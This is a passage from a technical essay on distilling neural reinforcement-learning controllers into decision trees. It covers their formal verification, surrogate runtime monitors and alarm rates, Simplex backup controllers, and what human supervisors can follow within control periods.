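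*The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) is the closest recent relative of Metis, though it comes from a different field. It concerns services that run language models and must decide when to give users a cheaper, lower-quality answer. The teacher is an optimal policy computed from a mathematical model, and the paper fits a tree to it by minimising the value-weighted loss, averaged over the situations the teacher encounters. Each leaf is a rule that an engineer can enter directly, such as which kind of request to downgrade during a surge in demand. The evidence comes from simulation, so it lacks the test on live equipment that makes RL-CC valuable.

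*Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal, 2024) avoids the neural teacher by training boosted trees directly from reward. The trees did better than neural networks on grid puzzles with clearly defined objects, but worse on most Atari games when the input was the console's raw memory. The method adds a tree at every training update, so a long training run produces a far larger ensemble than RL-CC's ten trees. That ensemble would probably need distilling too before it could fit on a small card.

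Newer hardware has weakened the case for trees. *FENIX* (2025) describes a custom switch with an added FPGA that runs neural networks in less than 5 microseconds. The switch classifies traffic rather than controlling it, and a latency near 5 microseconds would still be too long for RL-CC, but the gap is much smaller than it was in 2022. According to *PCM* (2026), NVIDIA's own cards now provide custom programs with helper functions for fixed-point arithmetic, which a small network could use instead of floating-point arithmetic.

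These cards have far more memory as well. *Towards Simple Models of Complex SmartNICs* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists a 1.5-megabyte fast cache for the processors that handle traffic on NVIDIA's BlueField-3. Its model predicts that memory speed would fall by a factor of 25 for a large collection of trees that outgrew that cache. Ten small trees would fit easily, and so would the LSTM network that was too big for the card in 2022. Neither paper reports how fast RL-CC's networks would run on the newer cards. If the small network could now decide within 2 microseconds, an operator would no longer need the trees for speed and might prefer the network, which had higher goodput with 16 flows.

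## Letting the surrogate act, or letting it watch

If a surrogate replaces its teacher, an engineer can check the policy before switching on the machine it will control. If the surrogate only monitors the teacher, the teacher still chooses every action, and the surrogate is useful only if its alarms arrive in time and usually indicate a real problem.

### Turning a tree into a formula

A solver, a program that works out whether a set of equations and inequalities has a solution, can cover every starting state in a range at once, while a test episode covers only one. Decision trees suit solvers because each leaf amounts to a few inequalities and an action.

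Take the three-line cart-pole tree from the first section. Let $\theta$ be the pole's angle, $\omega$ its angular velocity and $a$ the push, with −1 for left and 1 for right. One decision by the tree is

$$(\theta_t \le -0.02 \wedge a_t = -1) \vee (\theta_t > -0.02 \wedge \omega_t \le -0.30 \wedge a_t = -1) \vee (\theta_t > -0.02 \wedge \omega_t > -0.30 \wedge a_t = 1)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". The solver also needs the physics. For a nearly upright pole, the task's standard constants give approximately

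$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + 0.02\,\omega_t, \qquad \omega_{t+1} = \omega_t + 0.32\,\theta_t - 0.29\,a_t$$

The engineer repeats both parts for every step and adds the range of starting states. She then adds the condition that the pole passes its limit at some step, which is the opposite of what she hopes to prove. If the solver finds numbers that satisfy the formula, they describe an episode in which the tree drops the pole. If it proves that no such numbers exist, the tree is safe from every starting state in the range, for that many steps and in that model of the physics.

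The difficulty is the number of steps. A tree with three leaves allows up to $3^{10}$ = 59,049 sequences of leaves over ten steps, and about $10^{95}$ over 200. A solver can rule out most of them early, but the problem still quickly becomes intractable as episodes get longer.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* avoided this problem for its simplified Pong. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit vertically per step, so the ball takes at most 40 steps to go down and come back up. The solver only had to check that every ball starting in the top half gets back there within 40 steps, because the same result then applies from that point on, indefinitely. The check exposed the losing position near the edge of the screen, which an extra test in the tree later fixed. Lengthening the paddle from eight units to nine also removed the failure, so a counterexample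 can suggest a change to the system being controlled as well as to the policy.

### What a ten-step proof leaves out

For cart-pole, the same paper replaced the true physics with a linear approximation and checked only the first ten steps, or 0.2 seconds of balancing. The solver took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up for those ten steps. On the standard task, a policy that always pushes the same way drops the pole after about nine steps, so a ten-step proof rules out little more than failures of that kind.

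König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, checked whether decision trees controlling a cart-pole stay safe for up to 200 steps. Their program starts with a box that contains every starting state. The tree's thresholds cut the box into pieces, each with a single action. The program works out where each piece goes in one step, encloses the result in a new box, and repeats. The new boxes are slightly too large, but they contain every state the tree could reach. If no box touches the unsafe region, the tree is certainly safe for the steps checked. If one does, the tree may really fail, or the overlap may come only from the box's extra space.

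They extracted 21 trees with VIPER, and none passed. For 20 of them, simulation also found real failures before step 200. One tree with an average return of at least 490 out of 500 failed from 12 of 100 million random starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 0.01 per cent chance of including such a failure. The three trees with the highest returns, including that one, passed the ten-step check.

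König and colleagues also used failed proofs to improve trees trained directly from reward. They traced each unsafe box back ten steps and retrained the tree, starting half of its practice episodes from there. On cart-pole, the average number of steps they could prove safe rose from 64 to at least 93, but the average return fell from 496 to 423. On Mountain Car, 53 of 60 runs ended with a tree that provably reaches the goal from every starting position, compared with 46 of 60 when the retraining ignored the counterexamples. An engineer could retrain a surrogate in the same way to make it safer, but it would then copy the original controller less closely.

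### Between two decisions

A drone can leave its safe corridor and return within one control period, and a check made only at the moments of decision will miss this. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) presented the first method that follows a tree-controlled system through the whole period. The method tracks sets of states through the continuous motion and splits a set when one of the tree's thresholds crosses it.

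Their cart-pole tree has the same shape as the three-line tree, with thresholds of −0.014 and −0.201. They proved that it keeps the pole within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of vertical for unlimited time. The paper gives this limit in degrees at one point, which does not fit the tree's thresholds. The proof extends to unlimited time because the program eventually stopped finding new states. It covers only the pole's angle, whereas the check by König and colleagues also fails a tree if the cart runs off the track, which may partly explain why their trees did worse.

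The method also verified a 177-node tree that steers a simulated quadrotor. The paper gives the verification time as 84 seconds in one place and 6.5 minutes in another. Earlier researchers needed at least ten minutes to verify the neural teacher for each of 16 groups of starting states.

Schilling and colleagues prove that no algorithm can settle every case over an unlimited time horizon, even for very simple physics. In practice, the difficulty depends less on the size of the tree than on how often a set of states straddles a threshold. A first attempt failed on the cart-pole variant in which the pole starts hanging down. Policies made of several trees, like the one on NVIDIA's network cards, need other tools, such as the one described in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*.

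### Robustness and stability

Nobody has equations for Atari's Pong, so a solver cannot prove that a tree never loses it. An engineer can still measure robustness, which is how far the inputs can change before the policy picks a different action. Each leaf of a tree covers a box of states, so a program only has to find the nearest box with a different action. For the 769-node Pong tree, this took under three seconds for each of five random states, and the inputs could change by 0.5 to 2.8 units. For a network trained on the same inputs, the measurement took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Robustness is a weaker property than safety, because a robust policy can still choose a bad action.

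A stable system settles at its target instead of just staying within limits. The cart-pole tree and its neural teacher both earned perfect returns, but neither was stable. To get a stable tree, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* replaced the neural teacher with a conventional controller computed from the equations of motion. The resulting tree has one test, with a linear formula in each leaf.

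The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a formula that works like a measure of energy:

$$V(s) = s^{\top} P s$$

Here $s$ holds the four inputs, and a solver chooses the numbers in the matrix $P$. The function is zero when the pole is upright and motionless in the middle of the track, and positive everywhere else. If it always decreases while the tree is in control, the system must settle at that point. The solver took 3.9 seconds to prove this for all states in which every input is within 0.03 of zero, using a close approximation of the true physics. This region is small, since the pole can lean by less than two degrees.

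### A proof covers only the policy that acts

None of these proofs applies to a teacher that is still in control.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* tried to close this gap for teams of five to seven simulated drones. The decision trees chose the same action as the networks they were distilled from in 97.9 per cent of test states. A program then calculated how likely the trees were to violate each of 18 requirements, and they met 16. For example, the probability of a collision was 0.3 per cent, below the limit of 1 per cent. But five drones make 1,000 decisions in 200 steps, and at 97.9 per cent agreement, about 21 of the networks' decisions would differ from those of the trees the program analysed.

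The researchers therefore also simulated the original networks, and the results differed from the calculated ones by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that the networks are about as safe as the trees. However, the evidence comes from the simulation, which an engineer could run without any trees and which, like any test, can miss a rare failure.

A proof about the surrogate also holds for the network if the surrogate is an exact copy. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts networks into "soft" decision trees that compute the same policy. But an exact copy has to reproduce every detail of the network, so it loses the simplification that makes most surrogates readable.

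### Fitting a monitor into the control period

A monitor that can block a bad action has to finish before the action is due. If one processor runs the teacher and then the surrogate, the condition is

$$t_{\text{sense}} + t_T + t_S + t_{\text{compare}} + t_{\text{override}} \le C$$

where $C$ is the control period, $t_T$ is the teacher's running time, and $t_S$ is the surrogate's, including the time to extract its readable inputs. If the two run side by side on separate processors, only the slower one counts:

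$$t_{\text{sense}} + \max(t_T, t_S) + t_{\text{compare}} + t_{\text{override}} \le C$$

The timing budget must use worst-case times. Suppose sensing takes 1 millisecond, the teacher 12, and the surrogate 9, mostly to find objects in a camera image. Comparing the actions and overriding the teacher takes another 1. Running the teacher and surrogate one after the other takes 23 milliseconds in total and misses a 20-millisecond deadline, while running them in parallel takes 14. When the inputs are simple numbers, the choice hardly matters, because a small tree adds only microseconds.

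When a surrogate only monitors its teacher, the teacher still has to run fast enough to meet the deadline. On NVIDIA's network card in 2022, the small neural network was too slow to do so, so the trees could replace it but could not have monitored it.

The conditions are looser for a monitor that only reports, because the teacher's action goes out at once and the comparison can finish later. The monitor still has to keep up with the flow of decisions or skip some. If it checks every tenth state, it has a 90 per cent chance of missing a fault that lasts one step.

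### How many alarms to expect

If the monitor raises an alarm at every disagreement, the number of alarms per hour is

$$3600 \times \text{decisions per second} \times (1 - \text{agreement})$$

The table applies the formula to several controllers. It assumes that the power-grid controller makes a decision every five minutes.

| Controller | Decisions per hour | Agreement | Alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
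| Cart-pole | 180,000 | 99% | 1,800 |
| Cart-pole | 180,000 | 99.9% | 180 |
| Pensieve, for one video viewer | 900 | 84.3% | 141 |
| Power grid, 100-leaf tree | 12 | 78.3% | 2.6 |
| Any controller with a five-minute period | 12 | 95% | 0.6 |

The controller's speed matters more here than the surrogate's fidelity. The power-grid tree is the least faithful surrogate in the table, but an operator could tolerate its alarms.

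Industrial plants have long studied how many alarms a person can handle. Their best-known guide is EEMUA 191, from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, whose fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005) reports that the guide recommends an average of less than one alarm per ten minutes in normal operation and calls one or two in ten minutes "manageable". About a third of the 37 operator consoles in that study met the recommendation, and another quarter were in the manageable range. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering reports the same ceiling, 12 new alarms an hour per operator, for EEMUA 191 and for two international standards, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682. According to ABB, which sells control systems, the guide's limit is ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset.

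At 99 per cent agreement, the cart-pole monitor raises 1,800 alarms an hour, 150 times the hourly ceiling. To stay below six alarms an hour at fifty decisions a second, a surrogate would need 99.997 per cent agreement. Even then, its alarms would use up the operator's whole allowance, which also has to cover every other alarm in the plant. Disagreements tend to come in runs, so counting each run as one alarm helps. If runs average ten steps, this reduces the 1,800 alarms to 180, which is still 15 times the ceiling.

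### How many alarms are real

A low alarm rate is not enough if nearly all the alarms are false. Suppose the teacher makes a faulty decision in 1 of every 10,000 steps. The surrogate disagrees with it in 90 per cent of those steps, and also in 1 per cent of normal steps. In a million steps:

| | Steps | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 100 | 90 |
| Normal | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or 0.9 per cent. An operator would have to investigate about 112 alarms to find one fault, and she would probably stop looking long before that. Catching every fault would raise the share of real alarms only to 1 per cent. For half of the alarms to be real, the surrogate's false disagreements would have to fall to 0.009 per cent of normal steps.

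### Filtering the alarms

Many disagreements do no harm, so an engineer can set the monitor to raise an alarm only when the value-weighted loss exceeds a threshold. This loss is the teacher's estimate of the return lost by taking the surrogate's action once. With the invented cart-pole values used earlier, a threshold of 50 points would remove the alarms raised when the pole is upright and keep those raised when it is about to fall.

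This filter relies on the teacher's own Q-values. Suppose the pole is falling to the right and only a push to the right can save it, but the teacher has rarely seen this state. It values left at 400 points and right at 390, so it pushes left. The surrogate would push right, but the teacher's values differ by only 10 points, so the filter hides the disagreement and the pole falls. Networks tend to be least accurate in unfamiliar states, where a warning would be most useful. The filter can also hide a long series of small losses that add up to a large one.

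Another filter raises an alarm only if the disagreement persists. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management* lists timers that do this among the standard ways to suppress fleeting alarms. If disagreements occurred independently on 1 per cent of steps, three in a row would occur about once in a million steps, or once every five or six hours on cart-pole. Real disagreements cluster, so the reduction would be much smaller. The filter also misses any fault that does its damage in one step, such as a wrong push when the pole is close to its limit. Waiting for a third disagreement delays the alarm by 40 milliseconds on cart-pole and by ten minutes in a power grid with five-minute steps.

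An engineer could combine the two ideas by adding up the estimated losses from disagreements over the last second or so and raising an alarm when the total passes a limit. This would catch one serious disagreement or many minor ones, but it would still depend on the teacher's estimates.

### When the surrogate copies the fault

The calculation above assumed that the surrogate disagrees with 90 per cent of the teacher's faulty decisions. That is optimistic, because distillation trains the surrogate to reproduce whatever the teacher does. If it copies faulty decisions as well as it copies others, it disagrees with only 1 per cent of the faulty ones. A million steps then produce 10,000 alarms, of which one marks a faulty decision. That share, 0.01 per cent, equals the share of faulty steps overall, so an alarm gives the operator no information about whether a step is faulty.

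For example, the tree that Metis extracted from Pensieve, like the network, rarely chose the best bitrate on a steady connection. A monitor based on that tree would not have flagged this fault, even though it occurred at almost every step.

A faithful copy is better at detecting changes that happen after extraction. If somebody installs the wrong version of the teacher network or part of its memory becomes corrupted, the surrogate still behaves like the original, so the two may disagree. A checksum of the stored weights is a more reliable test for such changes and takes less computation. The surrogate may also disagree when the teacher reacts to something missing from the surrogate's inputs, such as a flicker in the camera image.

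The best defence of surrogate monitors is that people can read the rules before using them. A reviewer who notices that a tree never chooses one of the six bitrates can test the network for the same fault, correct the tree, and install the corrected version as a monitor that disagrees with the network where the network is wrong. A solver can help her find such faults, because every counterexample it finds for the tree is a state worth testing on the network. If the network handles that state correctly, as it did in the simplified Pong, the fault came from distillation, and correcting the tree prevents a false alarm.

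This defence works only if the reviewer recognises the fault and the tree is small enough to read in full, which Pensieve's is not. It also changes the engineer's goal, because the best monitor is a faithful copy with deliberate corrections, which should agree with the teacher slightly less than the original copy does.

### Monitors that do not copy the teacher

A monitor can also watch for bad outcomes instead of unusual actions. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) trains a separate model to predict the parts of a controller's future return, such as video quality and stalling time. The monitor raises an alert when one of these predictions passes a threshold. In tests on recorded network conditions, it detected most large drops in video quality and most long stalls, with few false alarms. The predictor runs in less than 10 milliseconds, fast enough for video. Because it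 predicts consequences, it can warn about a bad decision that a faithful surrogate would repeat. But it is a neural network, so people can't read its rules, and it reuses the controller's internal representation of the state, so it may miss whatever the controller misses.

The Simplex architecture goes further in separating the monitor from the controller. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes its three parts: a complex controller that normally runs the machine, a simple backup controller that engineers can test exhaustively, and a decision module that chooses between them. Both controllers compute an action at every step. The module checks the machine's state rather than comparing the actions, and gives control to the backup if the machine is about to leave a set of safe states.

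A system can be within its limits and still be unsafe if no action can keep it there. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which can no longer avoid hitting it. Similarly, a cart-pole whose pole leans at 11 degrees and is falling at 1 radian per second will pass the 12-degree limit at the next step whatever the policy does. The module therefore has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover.

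A slower monitor has to switch to the backup earlier. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule that shrinks the set of recoverable states by the farthest distance the system can move in one time step. If the pole never turns faster than 1 radian per second, a 20-millisecond time step requires a margin of 0.02 radians, or just over one degree. At 100 milliseconds, the margin would be nearly six degrees, about half of the permitted range, and the backup would take over far more often than necessary.

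Hobbs and colleagues describe how a system of this type saved a student pilot's life in May 2016. He passed out during a hard turn in an F-16, and the aircraft fell from 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system automatically detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The "complex controller" in this case was the pilot, and the system needed no model of how he made decisions. For the same reason, engineers do not have to verify the safety mechanism again when they retrain a neural controller, whereas a surrogate monitor goes out of date with every new version of its teacher.

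The two designs also differ in how they use redundancy. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) stresses that the two controllers in Simplex have different designs and specifications, so they are less likely to fail together. A distilled copy is built to the same specification as its teacher.

To use Simplex, engineers need a model of the machine to work out which states are recoverable, and a cautious estimate makes the backup take over when nothing is wrong. An abrupt change of controller can also jolt the machine. In the traditional design, the backup then stays in control permanently. More recent versions, such as the one in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), return control to the main controller once the system is safe and stable. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, also retrain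 the neural controller after it has proposed an unsafe action. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, check the backup's plans while the system is running instead of requiring the backup to be verified in advance. This adds to the computation that must fit into each control period.

A verified surrogate could itself be the backup. The neural teacher would control the machine most of the time, and the tree would take over before the system left the states covered by the tree's proof, so the proof would protect the system even while the teacher acts. This works only if the proof covers a large enough region. The stability proof for cart-pole guarantees recovery only when every input is within 0.03 of zero. A single standard push changes the cart's velocity by about 0.2, so the tree would have to take over almost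 at once. The proof by Schilling and colleagues may be a better starting point because it applies for unlimited time, although the engineer would have to add a limit on the cart's position. A backup tree does not need to resemble the teacher, and it may be safer if it behaves differently.

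## What a human supervisor can follow in the time available

A backup controller can take over within one control period, but a person needs seconds, or minutes if she has to understand a decision before responding. How useful a readable surrogate is to her therefore depends on what she has to do with it and how soon.

### Three arrangements and their time limits

A supervisor can approve each action before the machine takes it, watch the machine and intervene when something goes wrong, or review its decisions afterwards. Approval leaves the least time. She has to notice the request, read the recommendation, judge it and respond, all within the control period $C$:

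$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{read}} + t_{\text{judge}} + t_{\text{respond}} \le C$$

If the supervisor only monitors the controller, it acts without waiting for her approval. She then has to respond before a fault causes harm, and the harm may come after many control periods or in less than a second.

A reviewer has no deadline for any single decision, but there can be too many to read. An hour of cart-pole produces 180,000 decisions. At ten seconds each, reading them all would take 500 hours, so she needs software to pick out the ones worth reading.

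Many measurements of how quickly people take over from a machine come from automated driving. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 studies and reports an average of about 2.7 seconds. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports times that ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when drivers in a simulator took over without urgency.

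Drivers can have their hands on the wheel before they have the car under control. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off.

The next table uses the 2.7-second average to show which arrangements are realistic at different speeds. This average underestimates the time a supervisor needs, because a driver who takes over doesn't have to read an explanation first.

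| Controller | Control period | Decisions in 2.7 seconds | Approve each action? | Watch and intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm or quadcopter | 3 ms | 900 | no | only for slow faults |
| Cart-pole | 20 ms | 135 | no | no |
| Driving | 100 ms | 27 | no | sometimes |
| Video bitrate | 4 s | fewer than 1 | barely | yes |
| Power grid | 5 minutes | fewer than 1 | yes | yes |

A supervisor cannot intervene in cart-pole because a policy that keeps pushing the wrong way drops the pole in about 0.2 seconds. A driver may be able to intervene if the danger is far enough ahead, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds. Supervisors can review the controller's actions afterwards in every row of the table.

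Judging an action is harder than taking over, and time pressure makes people worse at it. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) describes a maze game, played at three speeds, in which people labelled each move as right or wrong. Their accuracy fell as the time per move shrank. They were also worse at catching incorrect moves, which is what a supervisor is there to do, than at confirming correct ones. Their best accuracy on incorrect moves was about 53.4 per cent, hardly better than guessing. A labelling task designed to help people might give better results, since this experiment was meant to show that brain signals give better feedback than manual labels.

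Understanding a decision may take far longer. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), 124 people with no training in AI studied 14 decisions by a program that played a strategy game. They had up to 12 minutes for the first decision and up to 8 for each of the others, including time to answer questions. A trained operator would probably be faster, but one who needed eight minutes could not approve each action of a controller that acts every five minutes.

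### A decision tree for grid operators

Power grids are among the few systems slow enough for an operator to approve every action. Dmitruka and Freivalds, whose 100-leaf tree illustrated action agreement earlier, published their study of topology control in June 2026. Topology control changes how lines, generators and consumers connect inside a substation. This reroutes power, which can relieve an overloaded line without disconnecting anyone.

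The simulated grid has 14 substations, 20 lines, 6 generators and 11 loads, and the controller chooses among 219 actions. The neural teacher has two hidden layers of 256 units. A line's loading is the share of its thermal limit in use, so 1.0 means the line is at its limit. The simulator may disconnect a line that stays overloaded.

A grid needs no intervention most of the time, and a surrogate fitted to ordinary operation would mostly learn to do nothing. Dmitruka and Freivalds therefore kept only states in which at least one line was loaded above 0.85. Because intervention becomes relevant at about 0.9, the data also include states just below that point. For each state they drew three actions from the teacher's probabilities, so the same state can appear with three different actions.

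One surrogate is a 100-leaf tree with 199 nodes and a longest path of 18 tests. The other is a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 much larger trees and has 190,628 nodes in total. An operator could trace a path through the single tree within five minutes, but nobody could follow the forest.

The forest was larger than the tree but copied the teacher less closely. It chose the teacher's most probable action in 63.3 per cent of test states, compared with 78.3 per cent for the tree. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the forest blended the contradictory labels, while the small tree chose the most common action. The tree's action was among the teacher's three most probable in 99.9 per cent of states. A surrogate that always chose the action the teacher takes most often might score well on either measure.

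The researchers then let each controller run the grid for 100 episodes of up to 6,048 steps, or three weeks. The last column shows the total running time divided by the number of steps.

| Controller | Average survival | Episodes that lasted three weeks | Average reward | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 1,584 steps | 3 | 1,821 | 3.83 ms |
| Neural teacher | 3,884 steps | 37 | 4,530 | 3.15 ms |
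| Decision tree | 4,728 steps | 59 | 5,584 | 3.00 ms |
| Random forest | 4,728 steps | 59 | 5,581 | 3.15 ms |

Both surrogates kept the grid running longer than their teacher did. One explanation Dmitruka and Freivalds offer is that the teacher, whose training had not fully converged, still picks some of its actions at random, while the surrogates always choose the same action in the same state. Making the teacher always take its most probable action would test this, but they report no such run.

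The two surrogates also performed almost identically, even though they agreed with the teacher at very different rates. Over all 100 episodes, their total survival differed by two steps out of about 472,800. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from one or two switching actions that both surrogates learned. A controller that always took the action the teacher chose most often would have been a useful comparison. If it had performed as well, an operator could apply that single rule instead of following a tree of 100 leaves.

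Dmitruka and Freivalds claim that the surrogates need only a fraction of the teacher's compute at inference, but these timings cannot confirm it. The controller that does nothing takes the longest per step, so nearly all of the time must go into simulating the grid and starting episodes. Running a few milliseconds faster would not matter anyway, because each step covers five minutes.

### A tree that relies on other inputs

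Dmitruka and Freivalds used permutation importance to find which inputs each policy depends on. They shuffled the values of one input among the test states and measured how much worse the policy did. The teacher depended mainly on line loadings, above all that of line 11. Both surrogates depended mainly on topology. Their most important input, which the tree tests first, was the busbar to which grid element 8 is connected.

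How the researchers selected the data may have contributed to the shift. Every training state already had a heavily loaded line, so testing whether the grid was under stress was less useful to the tree. The connections also reflect the teacher's earlier actions. If the teacher usually makes one switch and then another, a tree can predict the second switch by checking for the first, without using the loading that prompted both. Permutation importance is uncertain when inputs are correlated, as Dmitruka and Freivalds acknowledge, and connections and loadings are closely linked in a power grid.

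Suppose the tree recommends reconfiguring substation 8 because element 8 is on a certain busbar. The operator learns that the teacher often makes this switch in stressed states with that connection, but not why, or whether it would still do so if line 11 were lightly loaded. The tree might give the same answer at any loading, so to find out she would have to query the teacher while varying only the load on line 11.

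The tree can also make the teacher seem more consistent than it is. Its largest leaf, with 89.6 per cent of the samples, always recommends the same reconfiguration of substation 8. In the recorded data, the teacher chose that action about 2,700 times and its second most common action about 1,540 times. Even if these were the only two actions it chose, more than a quarter of the samples in that leaf must have the second action. An operator who reads the leaf as the teacher's rule would miss this variation.

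These points apply differently if the tree replaces the teacher. Dmitruka and Freivalds argue that operators already think about switching in terms of connections, so they may find a tree based on connections easier to check than one based on loading thresholds. But rules about connections may fail when the same connections occur under different electrical conditions. In one episode, the tree briefly pushed a line above 1.2 times its limit. The simulator tolerates short overloads, so the episode still counted as a success.

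The paper also lists the tree's determinism as a risk, because the tree may treat slightly different states alike when they need different actions. The paper recommends filters that block dangerous actions, checks on what would happen if a line failed, detection of unfamiliar states and a conservative fallback. It describes the tree as a candidate controller, not a safety-certified system. The evidence comes from a single small grid, and no operators took part, so the study does not show whether the tree would help anyone make better decisions.

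### Showing the operator what comes next

A grid operator may care more about what the controller will do after a switch than about the reason for the switch. The local policy trees of Mern and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, show the controller's likely future actions.

The program starts from the current state and simulates many possible futures side by side, all beginning with the teacher's recommended action. After one step the futures differ, because demand or the weather may have changed. The program runs the teacher on each future to get its next action, groups the futures by that action, and turns each group into a branch. It then repeats the process inside every branch until it reaches a depth limit or too few futures remain.

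Showing every possible action would produce an unreadable tree, so the user sets a limit $c_{\max}$ on the branches at each node and a fidelity target $\delta^*$. The program first tries a single branch for the teacher's most common action. It assigns futures without a branch to the closest available action and adds up the error. If the teacher provides Q-values, the error for one future is the teacher's estimate of the value-weighted loss from taking the action shown in the tree. The program keeps adding branches, from the most common action to the least, until the total error falls to $\delta^*$ or the node has $c_{\max}$ branches.

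For example, suppose that in 100 simulated futures the teacher would wait in 60, switch one line in 30, and shed load (cut off some consumers to prevent a blackout) in 10. The penalty for each future, in invented points, is 2 for waiting where the teacher would switch, 50 for waiting where it would shed load, and 20 for switching where it would shed load. The fidelity target is a total penalty of at most 100 points.

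| Branches shown | Total cost | Target met? |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 30 × 2 + 10 × 50 = 560 | no |
| Wait, switch | 10 × 20 = 200 | no |
| Wait, switch, shed load | 0 | yes |

With a limit of two branches, the program stops at the second row. The operator sees a tidy tree that misses its fidelity target and leaves out the emergency, because rare actions are the last to get a branch. The display should therefore warn her when the size limit stops the program before it meets the target. An engineer could also reserve a branch for the action that would be most harmful to omit.

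Mern and colleagues also let the tree constrain the controller. At each step the teacher chooses its preferred action from those the tree shows next, and when it reaches the end of a branch, the program builds a new tree. The operator can therefore approve several steps at once, knowing that the controller will stay within the branches she saw. A tree of five further steps covers 25 minutes in a grid with five-minute steps but would cover only a tenth of a second on cart-pole, so this approach only helps with fairly slow controllers.

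Building the tree takes time too. A thousand futures of five steps each need 5,000 simulated steps, or about 15 seconds at the grid study's 3 milliseconds per step. That is short enough to be practical, but an event with a 0.1 per cent probability in any one future still has about a 37 per cent chance of appearing in none of the thousand.

The promise also covers only the controller's actions, not their results. If something happens that the simulator did not include, the controller can still take only the actions in the tree, even when the teacher would choose a different one. An operator who approves such a tree therefore needs a way to cancel it.

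### Whether a readable tree helps people find errors

In their Ms. Pac-Man study of October 2025, Qian and Zhao recorded how long their 30 participants took to work out the tree's action and whether their answers were correct. After four trials, participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 (would not rely on its decisions at all) to 5 (would rely on them fully). The design also included pairs of game clips, one played by the original policy and one by the surrogate, with a trust rating for each.

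Qian and Zhao conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust, but the body of their paper gives no numbers for accuracy, response time or trust. The successor study, *ReShap*, charts answers, times and ratings but does not state averages in the text.

It is also unclear which tree the 50 participants in *ReShap* used. The paper's four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree printed in it starts by testing feature 13, which none of the questions provides. The questions do fit the tree in the 2025 paper, which tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.3, feature 4 at most 2,304.7 and feature 2 at most 6,694.6. The second question gives 6,892.5, 765.0 and 6,187.5 for these features, so all three tests hold and the answer is action 7. The charts in *ReShap* therefore probably describe the older tree from the 2025 paper.

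Even perfect accuracy in this task would not show that people can catch errors, because the correct answer is whatever the tree does. People do not have to judge whether the action is good or whether the original policy would have taken it.

Trust ratings do not show whether an explanation helps a supervisor catch faults. Suppose a supervisor sees 100 recommendations, ten of them faulty. She may give the tree a 5 for trust if she approves all 100 and catches no faults, but may well give it a 2 if she checks carefully and finds eight. A useful explanation should lower her trust when the controller is wrong, and a study can detect this only if it includes decisions known to be wrong. It would then count how many faults people catch and how many sound decisions they reject, with and without the tree, in the time they would have at work.

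*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who could see the workings of a small model were better at predicting its output. However, people who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, possibly because the extra detail distracted them. Estimating apartment prices is very different from supervising a controller, but the result shows that being able to follow a model is separate from being able to catch its mistakes.

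A more fluent explanation can also mislead. *ReShap* uses a language model to turn a path through the tree into plain text. In one example, the text describes the choice of action 7 as a high-certainty scenario for the agent, with about 99.7 per cent confidence. That figure is the share of training examples in the leaf that have action 7 (75,899 of 76,141), so it measures how uniform the leaf is. The neural policy may have been nearly undecided in many of those states, and a supervisor who reads "99.7 per cent" as the controller's confidence will check less carefully than she should.

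### Attention and skill

The participants in all of these studies know they have a decision to make, whereas a supervisor watching a reliable controller may go days without having to act. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a clock hand that moved one step each second and occasionally jumped two. They missed more of the double jumps after the first half-hour of a two-hour session. There were about twelve double jumps in each half-hour, or one in 150 steps, which is far more frequent than the faults of a well-trained controller.

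*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a second difficulty. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to deal with whatever the machine can't handle, so the operator has to take over in the hardest situations with little recent practice. An operator who has not been controlling the process also has to work out what has been happening before she can act.

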